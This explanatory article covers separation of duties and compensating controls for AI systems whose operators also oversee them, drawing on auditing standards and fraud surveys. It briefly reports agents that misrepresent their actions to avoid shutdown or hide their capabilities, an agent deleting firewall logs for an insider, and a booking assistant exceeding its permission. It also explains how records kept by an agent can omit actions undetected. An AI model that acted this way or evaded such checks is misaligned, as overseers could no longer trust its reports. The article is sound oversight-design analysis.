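# Compensating controls when the same people run and oversee an AI system

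## Separation of duties and what can stand in for it

Internal control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to keep its records accurate, its assets safe and its staff within the rules. One standard procedure is segregation of duties, which assigns authorisation, execution, record-keeping and checking to different people so that no one can both cause and hide an error or fraud. Organisations that cannot do this, usually because they have too few people, use compensating controls, which are checks that reduce the risk left when a normal control is missing.

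The same difficulty arises with AI. One person may deploy an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, such as by sending email or paying invoices) and be the only one who watches it. An AI laboratory tests the model it wants to release. A model grades its own answer. In each case the operator (the person, team or model that runs the system or carries out the task) is also the overseer, which checks what the operator did. Self-review is checking by the party that did the work or made the judgement.

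### Why control systems split the work

A bookkeeper at a small firm writes the cheques and also reconciles the bank account each month by comparing the firm's ledger with the bank's statement. She misreads an invoice for £1,500, writes a cheque for £5,100 and enters £5,100 in the ledger. The statement also shows £5,100, so the reconciliation passes. Only someone who checked the invoice would find the mistake, and she has no particular reason to check it. If she instead wrote the cheque to herself and entered it as a payment to a supplier, the amounts would still agree, but a colleague doing the reconciliation might look at the name on the cheque and ask about it.

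The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its staff guidance on small companies, *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), warns that a reconciliation may not serve its purpose if the person doing it also records transactions or has custody of assets. Custody corresponds roughly to execution here, since whoever holds the cheque book can spend the money.

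One limit of separation is management override, the use of authority to set aside a control that otherwise works. For example, the owner might tell the second bookkeeper to sign without asking questions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) that separation makes override harder but cannot rule it out, because two employees can collude. According to the PCAOB staff, small companies are more exposed to override because their senior managers take part in daily business and have fewer layers of management beneath them.

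### Checks before the event and checks after it

Preventive controls, such as a second signature on a cheque, stop a wrong action before it happens, while detective controls, such as a reconciliation, find it afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments.

Most compensating controls are still detective, because prevention usually requires a second person at the moment of action. A small office lacks that person but can spare someone for an hour later on. University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, a guide for the university's departments, describes one employee who accepts cash, records the deposits and reconciles the monthly reports. It suggests either management review, in which a superior who did not do the work examines the records or results, or a reconciliation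 by another unit. Some pairs of small units have swapped reconciliations. These checks all happen after the money has moved, and investigation, correction and recovery take more effort than prevention, so the university treats compensating controls as a last resort.

How much such a check catches depends on its details. The PCAOB staff describe an office-furnishings supplier where one employee has access to both the storeroom and the stock records. The purchasing manager makes periodic spot checks and compares the count with both the stock records and the general ledger, which the software prevents the employee from altering. Without that restriction, the employee could take a component and adjust both sets of books to match. If the employee could not predict when the manager would visit or which items the manager would count, the spot check would be a surprise audit. What a check catches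 also depends on its precision, which is the size of the smallest error it would reliably detect. A manager who reads only monthly totals will miss a diverted cheque that a line-by-line reading would show. Auditors have their own tests for whether a compensating control is good enough, under standards such as the PCAOB's *AS 2201*.

Late review does little harm when actions are infrequent. If a bookkeeper writes 40 cheques a month and someone reconciles the account monthly, a fault that begins at a random moment affects an average of 20 cheques before anyone checks. If an AI agent takes 200 actions an hour around the clock and a person reads its logs once a day, such a fault affects an average of 2,400 actions.

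Some actions cannot be remedied, so detecting them only lets people know what happened. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes a low-stakes example from an Australian gym's booking system. A user's AI assistant reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, responded by advising people to keep a human reviewing, approving and monitoring what agents do.

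Where managers cannot put a preventive control in place, GAO tells them to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. Some preventive controls, however, don't need a person at each action. COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations whose control framework many companies use, gives an example in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). An agent that matches accounting entries may post a match only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else waits for a human. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties. A lone operator again cannot meet that requirement, and could lower the threshold without anyone else's approval.

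### Honest error and deliberate concealment

Separation of duties addresses two risks: honest error and concealment, in which the operator shapes what the overseer sees. A control may work against one and be useless against the other. A bookkeeper who rechecks an invoice the next morning may catch her own misreading, but rechecking does nothing to stop her if she is stealing. A ledger she cannot edit makes theft harder to hide but does not correct a misread invoice.

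AI systems present both risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes models that make up plausible information when they lack knowledge and agents that misread vague instructions. It also describes systems that have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. People can also use an agent to conceal things. In one scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to them.

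The practical question in designing a control is whether the party that made an error can also alter the evidence of it, not what the model intended. The gym assistant took a shortcut that met the request but defeated its purpose. This counts as an honest error by that test, because nothing in the account suggests that the assistant tampered with a record.

### The four duties in an AI system

| Duty | In the cheque example | In an AI system |
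|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approving the invoice | Approving the system's actions, or the release of a model |
| Executing | Writing the cheque | Configuring and deploying the system, and giving it the credentials with which it acts |
| Recording | Entering the payment in the ledger | Holding the logs |
| Checking | Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement | Reading the logs, with the power to stop the system |

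Recent guidance already applies parts of this scheme. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and be unable to change their own privileges, and that people rather than the agent decide which actions need human approval. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, adds that an agent proposing a change should not control the tests used to evaluate it.

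These rules mostly separate the agent from the people around it and do less to separate those people from one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has developers build the logging, while deployers configure it, protect it and monitor the results. If the deployer is a single team, the same people keep the records and check them.

The agent and its team often write the only record of what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that such a record cannot establish that the agent kept to the rules. Suppose the log lists two emails, both with valid approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log would be the same in both cases, so no sound rule that uses only the log can return the verdict "supported". Signatures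 and hash chains (codes that link each entry to the one before, so that later edits can be detected) do not help, because they protect existing entries but cannot reveal that an entry was never written. The proof assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents them, and that any independent writer accurately records what passes through it.

It is easier to disprove the claim that every email was approved than to prove it, because one confirmed email missing from a complete, independent list of approvals is enough. A note in the agent's own chat window that the user clicked "confirm" does not make the approval record independent, since the note is still the operator's record. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash-chained log kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged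 all 28.

Their remedy is a second system that writes its own log, such as a mail gateway that every message must pass through. Logging is probably the easiest duty for a small operator to hand over, because an outside mail or hosting provider may already keep a log that the operator cannot edit. Keeping that log takes none of a colleague's time, but somebody still has to read it.

### Three situations in which the duties merge

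A person running an agent alone holds all four duties. She writes the instructions, approves the actions, keeps the logs in her own account and is the only one who reads them. Her approvals are weaker than they look, because she judges each action with the same understanding of the task that she used to write the instructions. A small team may be in much the same position if everyone in it built the system together. Separating the duties takes more people, but hiring does not solve the problem of speed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which limits the damage but leaves the duties merged.

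A large staff does not guarantee separation either. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents handled sales, accounting, purchasing and pay on four platforms. No single agent had conflicting permissions, but together they closed deals, booked the revenue, bought services and raised commissions, and no human reviewed the economics of the whole chain. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the deal's margin. Acciarri and Sullivan, consultants at the accounting firm PwC, do not name the company, and the story may be an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

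A laboratory that wants to release a model usually has enough people to separate duties, and may well have one team train the model and another test it. But the same management chooses the tests, holds the results, decides whether they are good enough and authorises a release from which the company expects to earn money. A separate testing team offers limited protection against an executive who can overrule it. Outside testers are hard to bring in, partly because few people know how to draw out what a new model can do, and the laboratories employ many of them. Outsiders also need access to an unreleased system, which exposes trade secrets and perhaps details of dangerous capabilities. Competition leaves little time for their work between the end of training and the release.

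Such an evaluation can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Zhao and colleagues scored a set of rules for spotting agents with more privileges than their tasks need. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the rules scored 0.654 overall, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent. Across the six sources of data, the rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and published its weak points. An evaluator with a release date to meet could truthfully report only the 0.654, omitting the comparison with flagging every agent and the variation between sources.

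When a model judges its own output, the same trained network does the work and checks it. If a favourable verdict releases the output with no human involved, the network also authorises it. Speed and cost drive this, since people cannot read everything that a model produces, and few are competent to check it on difficult tasks. COSO suggests comparing outputs across independent models. How much that adds depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers misses one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss one in a hundred, but if they miss the same errors, they will still miss one in ten. A model that answered wrongly because of a gap in its training has the same gap when it reviews the answer, and a second model trained on similar text may share it. For code, *Accountable partial understanding* recommends running the change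 against an existing set of tests that the agent did not write and cannot modify.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the evidence on compensating controls concerns people and money. Auditing standards and official guidance record what professionals accept and why, but not whether it works. Surveys of fraud cases can show which controls the victims had and how much they lost, though only for frauds that somebody discovered. Field experiments and natural experiments are the best sources on cause and effect, because researchers can see whether behaviour changes when inspection becomes more likely. Company and bank records help show whether organisations that separate duties poorly later have more trouble. Detailed reports on single failures show how a party that checked its own work kept the problem hidden, and what exposed it. Laboratory experiments measure how well people and AI models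 find their own mistakes, but in tasks simpler than real work. The track record of AI companies shows what they have done when evaluating their own models, and the laws, contracts and proposals on outside review show how much an outsider may see and publish.

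## What auditing standards and official guidance accept

Auditors of US listed companies follow a PCAOB standard, AS 2201, that includes a test for whether a compensating control is an adequate substitute for separated duties. The auditor treats the missing separation as a deficiency and assesses its severity, which depends on whether a misstatement in the accounts has a reasonable chance of slipping past the company's controls, and on how large that misstatement could be. If there is a reasonable possibility that they will fail to catch a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, the company has a material weakness and the auditor cannot call its internal control effective. A compensating control can spare the company that finding, but only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

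### How precise is precise enough

Suppose an error of $500,000 would be material to a company where one employee both records and reconciles payments. The finance director compares each month's spending with the budget and investigates any gap above $450,000. The director would miss two improper payments of $300,000 made in different months, even though together they exceed the material amount. With a threshold of $25,000, the director would probably catch both, if the budget is a good forecast of legitimate spending.

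The PCAOB staff's 2009 guidance on smaller companies lists the threshold for investigating differences and the quality of the forecast among the factors that affect how precise a control is. A check of revenue by product line is more precise than a check of the company total, and a regular check is more precise than an occasional one. A review meant to find errors is also generally more precise than one meant only to explain differences.

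Under AS 2201, the severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether an error has occurred. PCAOB staff also warn auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. Auditors have to test the control itself. Similarly, running an AI agent for six months without a known incident does not show that the monitoring would catch one.

AS 2201 also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. Asking people about the control gives the least and is never enough alone. Watching them perform it gives more, inspecting the documents gives more still, and redoing the check gives the most. By this ranking, an operator's assurance that she reads her agent's logs every morning is weak evidence. To redo her check, an outsider could read one day's log independently and compare the findings with hers.

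The materiality test is harder to apply when the harm is not financial. Materiality concerns a company's accounts, and an AI agent that deletes a customer's files or leaks a medical record may leave those accounts almost unchanged. GAO's version for federal agencies is easier to apply to such harms because it ties precision to risk tolerance. The less of a given harm an agency will accept, the more precise its control must be. But someone has to set the tolerance beforehand, and an operator who works alone has to set their own.

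### Substitutes for a small staff

The PCAOB staff accept that a company with few employees may have to achieve the aims of separating duties in other ways, such as bringing in outsiders. A consultant or temporary employee can perform a particular check, or an outside firm can take over a whole function such as payroll. This comes closest to real separation because a different person does the work. An AI operator could pay an outside bookkeeper to reconcile an agent's payments, although a bookkeeper may be poorly placed to judge the agent's code or emails.

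Management review is more common, and two examples in the staff guidance show how much its value can vary. At a video game developer, an accountant reconciles many bank accounts. Each month the chief financial officer checks that the reconciliations are on time and that someone has followed up on unusual items. The purpose of this review is to confirm that the accountant did the job, so the auditor does not expect it to catch misstatements by itself and can reduce testing of the reconciliations only somewhat.

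At a maker of alternative-fuel products, the chief financial officer reviews the weekly payroll summaries. He has ten years' experience with the company and knows its shifts and seasonal pattern well enough to spot a wrong figure. His threshold for investigating differences is low enough to catch errors that matter. The auditor accepts his review as a control over payroll, but only after testing the computer controls that keep the summaries complete and accurate.

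A manager who confirms that the operator has read an AI agent's alerts is doing the first kind of review. To do the second, the manager would need to know what a normal week of the agent's work looks like and read the transactions. The condition about the summaries applies too, since even an expert reviewer will miss an action that the operator or the agent left out of the report.

The storeroom example from the same guidance includes a year-end count of the components in addition to the purchasing manager's spot checks and the general ledger that the employee cannot alter. The auditor watches the count, reads the paperwork from some of the spot checks, finds out whether anyone resolved the discrepancies, and evaluates the restrictions on computer access. If the manager stopped making spot checks in March without telling anyone, the year-end count could still reveal a shortage, though perhaps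 nine months late.

Counting works here because the components exist independently of their records. An AI agent's work often produces nothing physical to count, but records held by others can serve a similar purpose, such as a payment on the bank's statement or a delivered email in the recipient's inbox.

COSO's advice for smaller entities is much the same. Managers can read reports of detailed transactions, check selected transactions against supporting documents, count assets, and review or redo reconciliations. COSO calls segregation of duties "not an end in itself" but a means of reducing a risk. So a company should ask whether its other controls address that risk and whether people apply them conscientiously enough.

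All of these substitutes rely on a manager who did not do the work. COSO's small entity has at least two people. Someone who runs an AI agent alone can read transaction reports and redo reconciliations, but nobody else is reviewing the work. Her checks may catch honest mistakes, particularly if she compares the agent's records with a bank statement, but they do nothing to stop her from concealing something.

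### When the manager is the risk

A manager's review is reliable only if the manager can be trusted. COSO notes that a founder who dominates a small company often knows it well enough to spot an odd figure in a report, but that this dominance usually also lets the founder override controls. AS 2201 therefore calls for auditors to separately examine the controls against such overrides.

The PCAOB staff's examples include an active audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting. In their example of a small utility company, the committee meets without management at least once a year to discuss what might tempt managers to override controls and how they could hide it. It also reviews the assumptions behind major accounting estimates, reads reports from the whistleblower programme and sometimes questions managers in sales, procurement or human resources, who are not directly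 responsible for the accounts.

A whistleblower programme helps only if somebody acts on the reports, so the staff suggest that auditors check what happened after past complaints. An executive who wants to inflate profits may do it at the end of a quarter with a few manual journal entries, the individual postings that make up the ledger. To prevent or catch this, the company can restrict access to the ledger, require two people to authorise manual entries, or have someone review the entries afterwards.

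An AI laboratory could copy much of this by having its testers report directly to a board committee, giving staff a protected way to raise concerns, and recording every change to a release threshold and every deletion of a test result. The chief executive might still overrule the testers, but the board would be more likely to hear about it. These arrangements need people whom the chief executive does not control, and COSO acknowledges that small entities struggle to find them. Board candidates may worry about personal liability or low pay, or suspect that the chief executive does not really want to share authority.

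### The payment-card rules

Companies that handle payment-card data face stricter rules on compensating controls. *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), the industry's data security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, covers these controls in an appendix. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the rules, a compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, give a similar level of defence, and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. For example, if a company already has to keep logs of a system, it cannot use those logs to compensate for another control that the system lacks.

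*PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* also reserves compensating controls for organisations with a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint, often an old system that they cannot update. A company cannot use a compensating control to excuse a requirement it missed in the past, so a control introduced in the autumn does not make up for a check skipped in the spring.

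Unlike the card industry's standard, AS 2201 does not require a company to justify combining duties. An auditor who finds them combined checks whether the remaining controls would catch a material error. Under the card industry's approach, an AI laboratory that skipped outside testing to meet a release date would have to document that date as its constraint and defend it to an assessor.

WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* requires separate roles for the systems where developers build and test software and the live systems that customers use, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Where a few people fill several roles, a note allows them to achieve the same goal with additional procedural controls. An AI team whose only engineer both writes an agent's instructions and deploys them is in a similar position.

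### How banks check their models

Bank regulators have had to consider who should check the statistical models that banks have long used to estimate things such as credit losses. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, centered on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence.

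Under SR 11-7, validation, the work of confirming that a model performs as intended, was generally the job of staff who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers often know best how to test their own model, so the guidance allowed them to do part of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed that work and carried out additional checks. An AI laboratory applying this guidance would use its developers' tests but have someone independent examine them and run more.

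When a bank could not validate a model properly, for instance because it lacked data, the guidance also called for senior managers to know about the limitation and compensate for it, perhaps by adjusting the model's output, restricting its use or relying on other models. Even someone working alone can restrict use. For example, an operator who cannot properly check an agent's payments can cap their size, although she can also lift the cap.

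In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which challengers should have enough independence to remain objective and enough standing to bring about change. But under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This gives banks more freedom to let people in the same part of the organisation check one another, but it also means that a separate validation department is not enough by itself. Likewise, a separate testing team at an AI laboratory is not enough if executives can overrule it.

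The new guidance also gives banks more discretion over when to review and validate models. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance lets the frequency depend on the model and its use. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring.

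The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and another regulator. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or AI agents. The regulators describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and expect banks to work out suitable controls through their general risk management. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The principle of effective challenge carries over easily to AI, but the regulators have not extended the guidance to generative AI or agents.

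### Rules against checking one's own work

An external auditor may save time by using tests that a company's own staff have done, but AS 2201 limits this according to the staff's competence and objectivity. The auditor should not use the work of people with low objectivity "regardless of their level of competence". The standard also rules out work by people who lack competence, however objective they are.

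Both halves of the rule cause problems in AI because many of the people able to test a new model work for the laboratories. However, the rule does not automatically exclude employees. The PCAOB normally expects internal auditors, and others whose main job is testing or compliance, to be more objective than their colleagues. A company can improve objectivity somewhat by assigning people only to testing or compliance.

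In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the payment-card council sets a stricter rule for its assessors, barring anyone involved in designing or implementing a control from assessing it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a consultant who set up the monitoring for a client's agent could not later certify that the monitoring works.

The international ethics code for accountants calls this danger a self-review threat, meaning that accountants may fail to evaluate properly a judgement that they or their firm made earlier. The Institute of Internal Auditors sets a cooling-off period in its Global Internal Audit Standards. It presumes that internal auditors' objectivity is impaired when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for during the previous 12 months.

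A cooling-off period makes some sense for people, who move to other jobs and may become less attached to their old decisions. It wouldn't help with a model that grades its own output, because the model will have the same gaps a year later unless someone retrains it.

### What COSO added for generative AI

Older guidance generally favors automated controls. GAO considers them more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error, and AS 2201 generally treats them as lower risk if the company's basic computer controls work. This is reasonable for software that applies the same rule every time. By contrast, COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI says companies should treat the system's output as a claim that needs validation, because it can be wrong while sounding confident and a vendor's update can change how the system behaves.

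COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using it. Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the matches after looking only at the AI's output is relying on it as evidence. The company should then keep records of the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved exceptions. If someone instead redoes all the matches, or a sample of them, and documents that review, the company is not relying on the AI in this sense, and the evidence requirements may be lighter. An operator who approves whatever an agent proposes adds very little to the agent's judgement.

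If an AI system does the monitoring, COSO wants people to monitor that system. Two people should control any change to the rules that trigger alerts. Rules that silence certain alerts should expire after a set time. Someone should test the system against past data and review the quality of closed cases. The expiry dates would help an honest operator who muted a noisy alert and forgot about it, but they are weak protection against an operator who muted it to hide something, because that operator can renew the rule.

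In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The team tested the system and found that it was highly accurate on clean PDF files but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The company began sending doubtful faxes for manual review and required reviewers to confirm the AI's findings before making legal decisions.

In another example, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The team discovered the omission by comparing the month's actual figures with what it had expected, a check that did not rely on the AI to detect its own mistake. COSO names neither company and gives no error rates, so the two cases illustrate how controls might work but not how often they work.

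### How much weight guidance can bear

These documents are good evidence of what experienced professionals regard as sensible. The PCAOB staff developed their guidance with auditors who had worked on small companies. The staff also consulted finance executives and revised the guidance after receiving 23 public comments. That process would probably have exposed unworkable advice, but it did not measure how many errors or thefts each control prevents.

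The documents also borrow from one another, so the fact that three bodies recommend management review is weaker evidence that it works than three independent findings would be. The PCAOB staff adapted the storeroom example from COSO's earlier guidance for small companies. GAO's explanation of precision is close to the PCAOB staff's, with a federal agency's spending commitments in place of a company's revenue.

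Their legal force varies as well. AS 2201 binds auditors of listed companies, and GAO's standards apply to federal agencies. The PCAOB staff guidance is not a rule of the Board. The 2026 bank guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. An AI operator outside these groups can adopt any of the controls voluntarily but gains no official approval by doing so. (Laws aimed specifically at AI developers impose separate duties.)

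Even AS 2201, which is binding, leaves much to auditors' judgement. It requires reasonable assurance and lets auditors assess whether there is a "reasonable possibility" of error without giving a percentage. For a simple check, though, an operator can calculate that probability.

### An AI agent that pays invoices

A small company's AI agent might make 250 payments a week of about $400 each, or roughly $1.3 million a quarter. The employee who runs the agent also reads its alerts. To compensate, the owner checks a random 10% of the payments each week. At five minutes each, these 25 checks take about two hours.

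Suppose that 50 of the quarter's payments are bad, costing the company $20,000. If each payment has an independent 10% chance of selection, the chance that the owner's samples contain no bad payments is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. If the owner recognises only half of the bad payments in the samples, each one has a 5% chance of discovery, and the chance of missing them all rises to 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

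| Bad payments in the quarter | Chance of missing all, if the owner recognises every one sampled | Chance of missing all, if the owner recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ($4,000) | 35% | 60% |
| 25 ($10,000) | 7% | 28% |
| 50 ($20,000) | 0.5% | 8% |

If "reliably" means a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment, an owner who recognises every bad payment can reliably detect a problem once it reaches 29 payments, or $11,600, a quarter. An owner who recognises half of them can reliably detect a problem once it reaches 59 payments, or $23,600, a quarter. Whether the check is precise enough depends on how much the company can afford to lose. To detect a problem of only ten bad payments just as reliably, the first owner would have to check about 26% of all payments and the second about 52%.

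Finding a bad payment does not recover the money. If there are 50 bad payments, a 10% sample will contain five on average, worth $2,000, so the owner has to search the rest after finding the first one. A random sample is also poor at catching rare, large losses. It would miss a single improper payment of $20,000 nine times out of ten, so it would make sense to check every unusually large payment as well.

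The 8% figure assumes that the owner has an independent chance of recognising each bad payment, which may be too optimistic. If all 50 went to one fake supplier with convincing invoices, the owner might either see through the scheme or accept every invoice. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the chance of missing every bad payment is about 50%, and a larger sample would barely reduce it. A different kind of check would help more, such as phoning the supplier on a number obtained independently. AS 2201 similarly tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them.

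None of the figures is valid if the operator picks the sample. A dishonest operator would leave out the bad payments, and an honest one might choose those with the tidiest paperwork. Selecting at random from a list that the operator or the agent prepared has the same problem, because a payment missing from the list can't be selected. The owner should draw the sample herself from the bank's record of payments.

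## What surveys of fraud cases show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which trains and certifies fraud investigators, surveys them every two years about occupational fraud, meaning fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. This survey is the largest source of data on how organisations fare with and without particular controls. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

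### How ACFE collects its cases

ACFE ran the survey online between July and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. Each respondent described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be finished, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who the perpetrator was.

The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The average loss was $1,457,000, even though ACFE caps the most extreme values before averaging. A few very large frauds pull the average up, so ACFE mostly reports medians.

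Losses grow the longer a fraud lasts. A third of the frauds came to light within six months, and their median loss was $40,000. The median was $100,000 for frauds that lasted 7 to 12 months and $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years. Most compensating controls are detective, meaning they catch fraud after it has started, so they could save money mainly by ending frauds sooner.

### Losses with and without each control

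ACFE asked which of 18 anti-fraud controls each victim had at the time of the fraud. It then compared the median loss at organisations that had a control with the median at organisations that lacked it, and did the same for duration. These six controls come closest to compensating for combined duties:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Months to detection with it | Months without it | Difference |
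|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 | 18 | 44% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 9 | 16 | 44% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 8 | 12 | 33% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 | 17 | 29% |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 | 15 | 20% |

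Proactive data monitoring means searching transactions for signs of fraud instead of waiting for a complaint. Job rotation and mandatory vacations temporarily separate duties by giving the work to someone else. A hotline can be a telephone number, a web form or an email address.

Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $9,300 a month both with and without surprise audits, which is what one would expect if the audits only ended frauds sooner. This calculation is rough, because the median loss and the median duration need not come from the same case. For management review, the result is $8,400 a month with the control and about $10,300 without it, so with the control, losses built up more slowly and the frauds were shorter. Perhaps thieves take smaller sums when a manager looks at the large ones, or perhaps the organisations differ in some other way.

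Segregation of duties is not one of the 18 controls. ACFE recommends it in a checklist at the end of the report but gives no figures for victims with and without it. The survey therefore can't show how much an organisation loses by combining duties, or how much of that loss a compensating control prevents. To find out, someone would have to look at organisations that combine duties and compare those that have a given compensating control with those that don't.

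### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Document examination and account reconciliation exposed 5% each, automated monitoring 3% and external audit 2%. Another 4% were discovered by accident. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

These shares can be used to test the comparisons in the table. Proactive data monitoring was in place at 49% of the victim organisations, but automated monitoring was the first means of detection in only 3% of all cases. Even if all of those detections happened at organisations with proactive monitoring, automated monitoring would have found only about 6% of the frauds there, and catching that few early could hardly halve the median loss.

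Some fraud that monitoring found may appear under another heading, for instance when a software alert prompted an internal audit. Employees may also steal less if they know that someone is analysing the data. But part of the 53% difference probably comes from other things these organisations do well.

About 83% of victims had their financial statements audited, and by the same calculation, external auditors found at most 2% or 3% of the frauds at those organisations. External auditors look for material errors, so they often have no reason to look for a $104,000 theft. Management review found up to 18% of the frauds at organisations that had it.

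ACFE also reports the median loss for each method of detection, but the figures in its chart and its statistical table differ for most methods. For frauds that came to light through law enforcement, the chart shows $890,000 and the table shows $500,000. The table covers only 1,044 cases, which may explain the discrepancy. In the previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), the chart and the table match.

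The 2026 chart and table do agree on which detection methods had the largest and smallest losses. Losses were largest when law enforcement or external auditors found the fraud, and smallest, at $66,000, when surveillance did. This is weak evidence about which method works best, because law enforcement and external auditors are more likely to come across a fraud once it is large.

### Rank, collusion and concealment

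Staff-level employees committed 41% of the frauds, managers another 41%, and owners or executives 16%. The median loss was $50,000 for employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Frauds by senior people also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months compared with 8 for employees.

Frauds committed by one person caused a median loss of $55,000, compared with $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups. By ACFE's calculation, groups of three or more took about $27,000 a month and lone perpetrators $4,600. Collusion may not cause all of this difference, since a large scheme may need more people.

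Segregation of duties is supposed to force a thief to find an accomplice. At least two people took part in 49% of the cases. The accomplices were often outsiders, with vendors making up 29% of them and customers 11%, while other employees made up 48%. Splitting duties among colleagues does little to stop a purchasing manager who takes kickbacks from a supplier.

Examiners also named the main control weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. These are judgements made after the event, and the categories overlap, since management review is itself an internal control. Examiners blamed override in about a fifth of cases at every rank, including ordinary employees. They may be using "override" more loosely than auditors do, to cover anyone who got round a control.

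Most victims (80%) changed their controls after the fraud. The most common change was to management review, which 37% of these victims introduced and 40% modified. Nearly all the examiners expected the changes to be at least somewhat effective, but ACFE did not check later whether they were.

Perpetrators hid the fraud in 89% of cases. They created false physical documents in 39% and false electronic ones in 28%. In 17% they deleted or withheld electronic files, and in 7% they forced or altered account reconciliations. All of these methods could deceive a manager who reviews only what the operator supplies.

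Duties are sometimes combined because one person won't share them, rather than because the staff is small. In 12% of the cases, the perpetrator had shown signs of being controlling or unwilling to share duties, and those frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months. Investigators may notice such signs more readily once they know who committed the fraud.

### Fewer substitutes at small organisations

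Small organisations are the most likely to combine duties, and they are also much less likely to have the substitutes. ACFE compared victims with fewer than 100 employees with larger ones:

| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| External audit of financial statements | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Hotline | 24% | 85% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% |
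| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% |

Some of these gaps are easy to understand. Job rotation needs a second person who can do the job, and an employee of a ten-person firm may doubt that a hotline is anonymous. The lack of surprise audits is harder to explain, because an owner can do a simple audit in an afternoon. Owners may not think of it, or may feel that it insults an employee they have trusted for years.

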